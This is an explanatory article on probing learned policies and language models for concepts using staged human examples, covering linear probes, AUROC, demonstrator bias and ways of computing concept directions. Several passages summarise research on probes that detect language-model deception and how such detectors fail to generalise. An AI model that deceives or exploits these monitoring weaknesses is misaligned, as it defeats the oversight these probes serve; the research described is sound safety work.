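# Finding Concepts Inside Learned Policies with Staged Human Examples

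## What it means to look for a concept with staged examples

A neural network learns from data, and nobody writes down the ideas it ends up using. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find those ideas inside the network. One method starts with an idea a person can already name, such as "stripes", "deception" or "giving way". The person collects examples that show the idea and others that lack it, runs both sets through the network, and looks for a consistent difference in the intermediate numbers the network computes. That difference may be the network's own version of the idea. It may also come from some other difference between the two sets of examples, and most of the difficulty is in telling which.

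The best-known form of the method comes from image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined a concept by a set of pictures chosen by an analyst, in some experiments just 30 from a search engine. From each set they computed a direction inside the network, which they named a concept activation vector. An image classifier works on pixels, while people tend to reason by grouping similar cases (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*). Language researchers were already training small classifiers on their models' internal representations to look for grammar, a practice that Belinkov (2021) traces to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*.

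### Policies, activations and probes

A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a study of robot monitoring, describes the typical case, in which the policy takes in a camera image, readings from the robot's own body and an instruction in words, and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next word as its action.

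A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. If a layer has 1,000 activations, a single camera image becomes a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

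score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀h₁₀₀₀ + b

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until examples with the concept score above zero and the others score below. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary between two groups of points, and the weights give the direction at right angles to it. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a flexible enough probe can work out the property for itself or fit noise. Its success then reveals little about the network.

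Even a linear probe needs to be tested on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. With thousands of activations and only a hundred examples, some flat boundary will separate the examples under almost any labelling, even a random one. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object in a standard image network, each on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all its training pictures correctly, but average accuracy on new pictures was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

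Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen held-out example that has the concept than to one that lacks it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the examples in the wrong order. Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

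### A warehouse robot

Imagine a warehouse delivery robot that learned to drive from recordings of human operators. It usually stops when someone walks in front of it. Its owner wants to know whether its policy represents "giving way to a person" or just brakes for obstacles.

She stages 40 scenes in which a worker walks towards a crossing that the robot is about to enter, and an operator with a remote control holds the robot back until the worker has passed. Her comparison set also has 40 scenes. In 20 of them the operator stops the robot for a parked trolley, and in the other 20 the robot drives past a worker who is standing still. She chose these scenes so that neither braking alone nor the sight of a person alone distinguishes the two sets.

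She then feeds the robot's camera images and wheel readings from all 80 scenes through the policy network on a computer, saves the activations of one middle layer, and averages them over each scene. She fits a linear probe to 60 scenes and tests it on the other 20, which are ten scenes of giving way and ten comparison scenes. Matching each giving-way scene with each comparison scene gives 100 pairs. If the probe scores the giving-way scene higher in 93 of them, its AUROC is 0.93.

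So the layer contains something that differs between the two sets. To find out whether it relates to giving way outside her staged afternoon, the owner uses the probe to score a week of the robot's ordinary driving. She watches the highest-scoring moments and a sample of the low-scoring ones to see when the robot is letting someone through. Then, on a closed course with a dummy on wheels in place of a worker, she subtracts the probe's direction from the activations while the network runs. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. If the robot no longer waits for the dummy but still avoids trolleys and keeps to its lane, the policy was using that direction.

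An AUROC near 0.5 could have meant that the policy lacks the concept, holds it in a different layer, or holds it in a form that no linear boundary can pick out. Barez and colleagues list inferring that a concept is missing from a weak probe result among the improper uses of probing.

### Where the labels come from

The owner's examples are staged because she set up the scenes herself and so knew which ones showed giving way. Texts that a person commissions from a language model are staged in the same sense. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty about one's limits versus overclaiming. The only human input for each pair was a one-sentence description.

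A program can compute labels instead. The owner might write a rule that marks every moment when a person is within two metres of the robot and its speed falls by half. She could apply it to a year of driving with almost no effort, but it would also mark moments when the robot brakes for a trolley while somebody happens to stand nearby. Computed labels work best when the property is easy to define. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used word lists to mark which product reviews contain a negation, and so could check every label exactly. Some properties of chess positions are also easy to compute. For example, a program can count the pieces in any position shown to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess network.

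With recordings of natural behaviour, someone labels the behaviour after it happens. Staff could watch old footage and mark each occasion when the robot gave way. The great advantage is that nobody in the footage was trying to demonstrate anything, but the labels are only as good as the judgement of whoever watched it. A language model can also do the labelling. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested probes on existing collections of text, including people's conversations with an AI assistant, in which GPT-4o had marked the high-stakes cases.

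Finally, a network that takes instructions can act out the concept on request. A researcher tells a language model to lie, records its activations while it does so, and labels them "deception". *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained a probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. This method differs from giving the network a story about a liar, because the network produces the behaviour as well as the activations. It is still easy to confuse with staging, because in both cases somebody asked for the behaviour.

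### What staging buys and what it risks

Staged examples let researchers search for a concept they have named in advance. Methods that work without labels find features in the network first, and people name them afterwards. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations down into many recurring components, and someone then has to work out what each one stands for. Other methods cluster fragments of images, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) notes that people have to inspect these clusters by hand. Methods without labels can turn up things that nobody thought to look for, but they aren't guaranteed to find a particular concept such as "giving way".

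Staging also needs few examples. In Scherbakov and colleagues' experiments, eight stories on each side were enough for a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions computed from separate batches of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. A small set of examples can therefore be enough to sort new examples well but not to establish which direction is right.

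Staging also helps when a situation is rare or when nobody wants to wait for it to happen. Checkervarty observes that labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts people most want to monitor, so probes for those concepts are almost always trained on synthetic data. The warehouse owner may have no footage of someone falling in front of the robot, but she can stage a fall with the dummy.

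A staged scene always contains more than its concept. Workers who know they are in a demonstration may glance at the robot, walk at an even pace and put on a clean vest. A probe can use any of this if the comparison scenes lack it. The comparison set matters as much as the examples do. Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by a pair of opposites rather than by the concept alone, because the same concept paired with a different opposite can give a different direction.

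There is no warning when the procedure goes wrong, because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, as Kim and colleagues point out. They guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random comparison pictures, and by rejecting concepts whose results are inconsistent. This catches meaningless directions, but it would not catch the workers' glances, which are there in every run. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that researchers often scrutinise a direction they found without labels but rarely question one that came with a name attached.

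### Four links between the examples and the behaviour

The owner has to accept four claims to conclude from 80 staged scenes that the robot gives way because its policy represents giving way.

1. The examples show the concept.
2. The network separates them from the comparison set because of the concept.
3. The direction also marks the concept in ordinary use.
4. The policy's behaviour depends on the direction.

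Each of these links can fail on its own, and a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another.

It is harder to judge whether examples show the concept for some concepts than for others. If the operator had stopped the robot long before any worker came near, the scenes would show waiting rather than giving way, and the owner could film them again. Deception is harder to judge. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that when a language model plays a liar in a fictional scene, it is unclear whether it is trying to deceive anyone or just following instructions. A better probe cannot resolve this, because AUROC measures agreement with the labels that are in doubt. Such labels can also be unreliable in practice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected cases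 in which models contradicted beliefs they had stated earlier, and about a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed the cases with full information.

Even if the scenes do show giving way, the probe may also respond to something else, and a perfect AUROC cannot rule this out. A calculation by Klein, adapted here to the warehouse, shows why. Let T be 1 when the robot gives way and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when the worker wears a yellow vest and 0 otherwise. Two possible scores are T and T + 0.5N. Only the second goes up when the worker wears a vest, but it still gives every giving-way scene 1 or 1.5 and every other scene 0 or 0.5, so both scores reach an AUROC of 1.

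A probe can even detect a concept fairly well without having been trained on any examples of it. For a concept such as "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gathered pictures without a horse that an ordinary probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a new probe to detect those instead. Across the 148 objects, these new probes recognised the actual object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. An ordinary probe could apparently achieve much of its accuracy by detecting things that merely tend to accompany the object.

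A detector can also fail in ordinary use because it has to handle kinds of examples it wasn't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues retrained language models as lie detectors on half of their kinds of lie. AUROC reached 0.95 on those kinds but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. Linear probes have the same problem, to a degree that depends on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59, not far from guessing, for whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

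Scherbakov and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they used their story-based directions to search real chats and web pages. For each of the 1,036 pairs, a judge model accepted at least one of the top-ranked passages as a clear example. The top of the ranking is therefore meaningful, although this kind of search cannot show how many instances a direction misses further down.

A layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, so finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that it affects the policy's behaviour. Belinkov observes that early work on probing largely assumed that a network uses whatever a probe can read from it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They kept the scene the same but changed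 the instruction to name a different object within reach. Linear probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, but in simulation a policy called π0.5 went for the old object in 86.5% of trials and for the requested one in 13%. The probes read activations at the words of the instruction, where one would expect some trace of the object's name, so their success was not strong evidence about what controlled the robot's movements.

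Steering tests this dependence directly, but it cannot make up for weaknesses in the other links. Barez and colleagues also caution that an intervention may alter several features at once. If the owner subtracts her direction and the robot keeps rolling towards the dummy, she has good evidence that the policy relies on something along that direction, but it could still be "something is moving close by".

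## How people produce the examples, and how showing differs from doing

The operator who made the warehouse robot give way to one worker after another did so only for the recording, and a person who knows that may brake earlier or wait longer than they would during real deliveries. Psychologists have measured how people change an action when they want somebody to learn from it. Such changes could keep the examples from showing the concept, because a scene can show how people demonstrate giving way without showing how they do it on a normal working day. The risk depends partly on what a person has to do to produce an example.

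### Gathering, composing, performing and marking

Gathering pictures takes the least effort. Kim and colleagues stress that the pictures don't have to come from the network's own training data, so an analyst can test an idea the network's builders never considered. Nobody acts anything out, but the collection can still be biased. Kim and colleagues computed a direction from photographs for the concept "CEO" and used it to rank a separate set of pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the original photographs. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

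A person who composes a situation has much more control. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese had always been in the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to nearly the same behavior. To separate the two, the researchers moved the cheese to different places within one maze, left the walls as they were, and compared the activations about halfway through the network. These activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers could see the active spot move with the cheese.

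They checked this with a second set of composed mazes. They copied the activations of the 11 grids from one maze into the network while it was processing another, and looked at a fork where the policy had to choose between the cheese and the corner. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the policy's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 cases. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the grids apparently carry a little information about something else. A composed maze with cheese in it is an example of "cheese is present", but not necessarily of "the policy is seeking cheese". Across about 5,000 mazes with such a fork, the policy went to the cheese in roughly 71%.

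Performing a task by remote control adds a person's movements to the data. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), 12 people used a cursor to drag a simulated robot arm around a screen because the pandemic kept them away from the real one. One participant knew what the robot needed but complained that "the interface makes it difficult to give those exact traces". Awkward controls can affect every example in ways unrelated to the concept.

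Someone can also mark the relevant moments after the recording. For *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) collected phone videos that 77 blind or partially sighted people had made of their own belongings, such as keys and remote controls. Of the 3,822 videos, 2,996 show an object by itself and 826 show it among other things. In those 826, the team drew a box around the object wherever it appeared. It was in view about 95% of the time on average, so a single label for the whole video would have been wrong for about one frame in twenty. Marking is harder when the concept is an action. If the warehouse owner marks her footage, she has to decide whether giving way begins when the robot brakes or when the worker turns towards the crossing.

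### Feature traces

Most staged examples either have the concept or lack it, but Bobu and colleagues asked for examples that have it to varying degrees. In their main case, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot plans its movements using a short list of features, quantities such as the height of its gripper above the table. None of these features explains the push, so the robot prompts the person to teach it a new one.

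The person does this with feature traces. She places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature "close to the laptop" is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. Formally, a trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the value of the feature, written φ, never rises:

φ(s₀) ≥ φ(s₁) ≥ … ≥ φ(sₙ)

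Each pair of states in a trace is a training example, since the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one of the experiments, therefore gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Because people's hands wander, the method treats the order as probable rather than certain:

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Values of φ range from 0 to 1, so even two states at opposite ends of the scale get an ordering probability of only 0.73. A small neural network learns to compute φ by maximizing the probability of the recorded orderings. The method also treats the starting points of all traces as equal in value, and does the same for the end points, so that 1 and 0 mean the same thing in every trace.

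Ten traces were enough for the 12 volunteers to teach useful features. The networks trained on their traces were far more accurate than untrained ones, and the study found no significant difference between the volunteers and an expert. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that learn from complete demonstrations. A person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then shows the robot how to combine them.

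Feature traces train a new feature rather than find an existing one. The small network starts with random weights and learns the feature entirely from the traces. If it succeeds, the traces contained enough information to define closeness to the laptop, but the robot may not have represented it beforehand. To probe an existing policy for this feature, a researcher would keep its weights fixed, run it on the states from the traces, and look for a direction in its activations that orders those states correctly.

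Traces might suit that purpose well, because the weak end of each trace can be compared with a strong end that has the same room, arm and demonstrator. But anything else that changes steadily during the trace, such as the time since the recording began, would produce the same order. Bobu and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained networks on both the positions of the robot's joints and the orientation of its gripper. Accidental correlations between the two made training surprisingly difficult. They reported results for networks that received only positions or only orientations, but a researcher probing a finished policy can't leave out half of its inputs.

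### A model of showing

People who show a child how to tie shoelaces move slowly, exaggerate their movements, and pause and repeat the important parts (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020, *Communication in Action*). This is an example of demonstrator bias, the systematic difference between how people act when showing a concept and how the concept appears when nobody is showing it. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard mathematical account of where this bias comes from.

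The account has three steps. It begins with a person who is just doing a task and mostly takes efficient paths. Next comes an observer, who sees a path and works backwards to what the person was trying to achieve. The last step is a demonstrator, who thinks about what the observer will conclude and favours paths that lead to the right conclusion. If R is the goal or rule to be taught and j is a path, or trajectory, the demonstrator chooses j with probability

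P_showing(j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α

Here P(R | j) is the observer's confidence in R after seeing j, and the sum is over all candidate paths. The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers informative paths. At α = 0 every path is equally likely, and as α grows the probability concentrates on the most informative path.

Suppose an operator has to steer the warehouse robot between a loading dock on the left and a charging station on the right. A colleague who is watching knows that one of the two is off limits but not which, and at first she thinks both equally likely. The operator can drive straight through the middle, which is the shortest path, or take a longer one that curves to one side. The numbers below are invented. The first two columns of percentages are for an operator who is just driving, and the last is for one who wants to show that the dock is off limits,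 with α = 2.

| Path | Driving, dock off limits | Driving, charger off limits | Observer's belief in "dock off limits" | Showing "dock off limits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 23% |
| Curves away from dock | 9% | 1% | 0.9 | 76% |
| Curves away from charger | 1% | 9% | 0.1 | 1% |

The straight path is equally likely under both rules, so it leaves the observer's belief that the dock is off limits at 0.5. The curve away from the dock is nine times as likely if the dock is off limits, so it raises that belief to 0.9. Squaring the beliefs for the three paths gives 0.25, 0.81 and 0.01, and the curve's share of the total is 0.81 / 1.07, or about 76%. An operator who is just driving takes the curve 9% of the time. If the owner used the demonstrations as her examples of "keeping away from the dock", most of them would show a path that is rare in ordinary driving.

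The formula for showing does not include path length, although Ho and colleagues exclude paths that are too long or that a person doing the task would almost never take. The model therefore predicts that demonstrators will sometimes go in loops if this lets them repeat an informative move.

### What people did when they were showing

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group was told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Two of the goals had one way in that was less ambiguous than the other, because fewer of its moves also pointed towards a different goal. People who were showing took that way in on an average of 1.82 trials per goal, against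 1.05 for people who were just doing the task, even though reaching a goal by either route reveals its location.

For the third goal, the model of good teaching predicted no difference between the groups. But demonstrators swerved, changing direction more than once, on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that demonstrators may have wanted to make their final move towards the goal look more direct.

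The second experiment comes closer to staging a concept, because participants had to convey a general rule. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, and participants lost two points for each step on a dangerous tile. White tiles were always safe. Everyone first practised with all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. Then the researchers told them which colours were safe and asked them to travel to a goal. Half of them were also told that another person would watch their route and use what they learned on a different grid. The points that person earned would be added to the participant's bonus.

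The demonstrators visited a greater variety of coloured tiles than people who were just doing the task. After first stepping on a coloured tile, they spent 87% of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for the other group. The clearest difference was in how often they returned to a square they had already visited, which averaged 1.38 times for demonstrators and 0.10 times for the other group. The two groups earned about the same number of points, so anyone who checked the demonstrations only by score would have missed the difference.

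Demonstrations of this kind teach better. Ho and colleagues gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which infers from someone's behaviour what they find rewarding. It recovered the true values of the colours more accurately from the demonstrators' routes, although its designers built it for people who are just doing a task. The later study, *Communication in Action*, showed the routes to new human observers. The odds that an observer judged a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the route came from a demonstrator. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds less, by a factor of about 1.14.

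Ho and colleagues also used the later study to rule out the simpler explanation that people who are showing make extra movements just because they move more randomly. They fitted two models to each participant, one of a person who only pursues the reward and one of a person who also cares what an observer will believe. The second model did not significantly improve the fit for people doing the task, but it greatly improved the fit for people showing it.

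### When a learner misjudges the demonstrator

If people act differently when showing a task than when just doing it, a learner might try to correct for the difference. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when the learner guesses wrong about which one a person is doing. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also cross the grass. It sees a woman walk along the pavement. If she is teaching, that is strong evidence against the grass, because a teacher who thought the grass was fine would have walked on it to show this. If she is just going somewhere, it is only weak evidence.

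Milli and Dragan compare a literal robot, which assumes that people are just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching. They prove that a literal robot that wrongly assumes a teacher is just doing the task always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot that wrongly assumes someone is teaching. This is because a person who teaches helps the literal robot at least as much as a person who doesn't. And when the person isn't teaching, the literal robot is by definition the best possible learner, so the pedagogic robot can't beat it.

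They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile data from *Showing versus doing*. The literal robot did slightly better even when people were teaching, where the pedagogic robot should in theory have won, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the pedagogic model describes. That model fitted 70.0% of the people in the showing group better than the literal model did, and the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group.

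This mixture explains only part of the result. In simulations where 30% of the teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's. Real demonstrators must therefore depart from the model in other ways. Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate description of how people mix the two styles did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model that better predicts what people will do can still be worse for working out what they meant.

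The warehouse owner can't correct her staged examples with a formula for how people exaggerate, because some of her operators will exaggerate and others will drive as they always do. She would have to look at what each of them did.

### Consequences for probes

These experiments measured what people do and what learners infer from it. None of them trained a probe on a policy's activations, so their implications for probing are inferred, although there is related evidence from language models.

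Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only gave it a reason to, and a second language model judged which of its answers were deceptive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception. A probe trained on instructed deception was at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. Instructed deception therefore captured part of what happens in spontaneous deception.

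The instructed examples did much worse on finer distinctions. Luikham also trained probes to tell whether an answer was honest, made something up or left something out. The probe trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though it classed nearly all the honest answers correctly. This result is for one model, and the labels came from the instruction in one setting and from a judge in the other. A language model ordered to deceive may also differ from a person demonstrating something.

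A probe can also score well by detecting traces of staging instead of the behaviour itself. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing text that revealed a behaviour, such as the instruction that asked for it, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. But staged data can transfer well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, probes trained on such instructions or on short role-plays reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on the study's test sets.

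Exaggerated demonstrations would probably distort a probe's cut-off before they affected its ranking. Suppose the operator always starts braking six metres from a worker and one metre from a trolley, and the probe relies on that distance. If its cut-off is halfway between, at 3.5 metres, and the robot normally slows for people at three metres, the probe will misclassify every ordinary case of giving way. Those cases would still score higher than stops for trolleys, so AUROC could remain perfect.

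People also tend to stage textbook cases. The participants in *ORBIT* filmed their belongings one at a time so that a recogniser could learn them. Massiceti and colleagues tested four such recognisers, which identified the object in 65 to 71% of the frames in new videos of single objects, but in only 50 to 54% when other things were in the scene. Clutter makes recognition harder whatever the examples, so tidy examples may account for only part of the drop. A chess teacher choosing positions to illustrate a strategic idea could also pick textbook cases.

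Good teaching can counter this tendency. Ho and colleagues point out that 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, because they rule out more wrong guesses. A demonstrator who is thinking about a learner may therefore give more varied examples than someone who is just doing the task, although she can only rule out the wrong guesses she thinks of.

What an observer learns from a demonstration depends on the alternatives they have in mind. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. An observer who expected it to go straight through learns that the robot prefers to avoid mud, but not how strongly. The robot can show this by driving through mud where the observer would expect a four-step detour. In the warehouse, an operator might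 vary the distance and the speed because she expects people to wonder about those. It probably wouldn't occur to her that a network could be responding to the workers' yellow vests.

Operators' personal habits are another risk. For one of the recognisers in *ORBIT*, accuracy on cluttered videos varied widely between users and fell as low as 25% for some of them. The users owned different objects as well as filming differently, so their habits can't explain all of the variation. Still, if one operator staged all the scenes of giving way, a probe could learn that person's way of braking. Testing the probe on scenes from an operator who contributed no training data would help reveal this.

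Demonstrations may also take a policy to states that it never visits on its own. A policy that has learned to travel efficiently will have met few of the loops that people make when they are showing how to do something. Feature traces go further, because they start where the feature is strongest. A trace for closeness to a laptop starts with the arm right by the laptop, where a well-trained arm should never be. Bobu and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one for teaching a new feature. But when someone is probing an existing policy, the activations in such a state may bear little relation to those in normal use. The search can still work in unfamiliar states. The maze policy had seen cheese only in the top right corner during training, and the 11 grids still tracked it in other parts of the maze.

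When an operator steers by remote control, the recording that the warehouse owner feeds through the policy may show situations the policy would have avoided. On its own, the policy might have braked two seconds earlier and never come so close to the worker. To check, the owner can let the policy drive from the same starting point, with the dummy in place of the worker, and note where its path departs from the operator's.

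## Turning examples into a direction inside the network

The warehouse owner has saved one layer's activations for her 40 scenes of giving way and 40 comparison scenes. She now needs a rule for drawing an arrow from the comparison points towards the giving-way points. Researchers mostly use one of two rules, and the two can produce quite different arrows no matter how much data there is.

### Two ways to draw the arrow

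The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues comes from a linear classifier such as the owner's probe. Its score, the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, is w·h + b for short, and the boundary consists of the points where this score is zero. If h and h′ both lie on the boundary, then w·(h − h′) = 0, so w is at right angles to every line within it. Such a vector is called a normal, and dividing it by its length gives the concept activation vector:

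v = w / ‖w‖

Any linear classifier will do. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and chooses the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. This classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest examples.

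The other rule needs no classifier. It averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

d = (mean of h over the concept examples) − (mean of h over the comparison examples)

When activations far outnumber examples, a classifier can learn a bad boundary. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes this problem for 216 examples and 768 activations, where logistic regression could learn a direction that classified held-out examples backwards. The fix was to compress the activations to 64 numbers before fitting and to reverse any direction whose held-out accuracy was below 50%. But reversal also turns a meaningless direction with 45% accuracy into one with 55%, so the owner would need fresh scenes to find out whether a reversed direction works.

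### Which layer, and which moment

Simple properties such as colours and edges tend to appear in a network's early layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tracked texture concepts in the image network ResNet50 during training. They ranked the textures by how early and how well a direction could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the first of the network's four blocks and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

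A direction is also specific to the layer it came from. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked the difference of means through transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The directions at the start and end of the layers where a concept formed had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. The owner can try several layers and keep the one that works best, but she should then test it on scenes she didn't use to choose it, because the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck.

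In image networks, a layer often has a separate set of activations for each part of the picture. Kim and colleagues join these into one long list, which for the last such layer of ResNet50 contains 100,352 numbers, or 2,048 for each of 49 positions. The resulting direction can therefore depend on where things are in the image. If the workers in the staged scenes always come from the left, most of the direction's weight may fall on that side. Averaging over positions avoids this but discards the location, which might matter for giving way.

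For a language model, the researcher has to choose which token (a word or part of a word) to read activations from. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activations at the concept word itself, such as "Jupiter", and subtracts the average over 100 other words. An earlier method by Lindsey instead gave the model the request "Tell me about Jupiter" and read the activations at the last token before its reply. Activations at the concept word probably reflect mostly its meaning, while those at the end of the request also reflect what the model is about to write. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so activations at a token before any sign of the concept can't contain it.

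The same choice arises with time steps in a robot's policy. The owner averaged over whole scenes, but if the robot gives way for only four seconds of a 20-second scene, most of the average comes from other behaviour. She could use only the second before the robot starts to brake, but she would then need an equivalent moment in the comparison scenes, or the direction might just represent "about to brake". She could also treat every video frame as an example, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if frames from one scene are in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well just by recognising the scene.

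### What the comparison set subtracts

Kim and colleagues usually contrast their concept pictures with random ones. The resulting direction can then include other things that the concept pictures share. Photos of striped fabric, for example, are mostly close-ups. If a network's activations were simply the sum of contributions from everything in the picture, the difference of means would be roughly

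striped fabric − random pictures = stripes + close-up

They also describe a relative version, in which the comparison pictures show a rival concept. Photos of dotted fabric are close-ups too, so

striped fabric − dotted fabric = stripes − dots

The close-up part cancels, but the direction now also points away from dots. It measures whether a picture is more striped than dotted, so a photo of a lake, which is neither, should score somewhere in the middle. Using several comparison concepts makes the result depend less on any one of them, so Kim and colleagues suggest comparing stripes with dots and mesh together. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) similarly cuts out the part of each image that shows a concept and compares it with cut-outs of other concepts.

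If the staged scenes were compared with a random week of the robot's driving, which would be mostly empty aisles, the resulting direction would combine "person", "braking" and "giving way". The owner's comparison scenes include parked trolleys and standing workers, which removes much of "person" and "braking" from the direction. A random week might also include some giving way, but that matters less. If one in ten of its scenes showed it, the difference of means would shrink by about a tenth and still point the same way.

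Accuracy can fall when the comparison examples are more like the concept examples, because the two are harder to tell apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted directions for medical findings in chest X-rays. They were surprised that accuracy was lower when the comparison X-rays had reports that ruled out the finding than when they were random. They suspect a problem with how they sampled the images. Random X-rays may also differ from the concept examples in more ways, which would make them easier to distinguish.

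### Why the best classifier can point away from the concept

Suppose a layer of the robot's policy has just two activations, h₁ and h₂. On average h₁ is 1 when the robot gives way and −1 when it doesn't. The average of h₂ is 0 in both cases. Both activations also vary from scene to scene, mainly because they go up and down with the lighting in the hall. Each has a variance of 1 around its average, and the correlation between them is 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

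The means are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference points straight along h₁. Giving way has no effect on h₂, yet a classifier does better if it uses h₂ as well. Take the score h₁ + c·h₂, where c is a number to choose. It averages 1 for giving way and −1 otherwise, whatever c is. Its variance is

1 + 2 × 0.8c + c²

which is smallest at c = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. Since h₂ is mostly a measure of the lighting, subtracting some of it from h₁ removes much of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, accuracy rises from 84% with h₁ alone to 95%.

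So the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). Its cosine similarity with the true difference is 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. More examples would not reduce this angle, because (1, −0.8) is the best direction for telling the two kinds of scene apart. But it's a poor direction for steering, because adding it to the activations would raise h₁ as intended but also lower h₂, as dimming the lights does.

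The general formula for this classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If all activations vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only changes the length of the arrow, and the classifier points along the difference of means.

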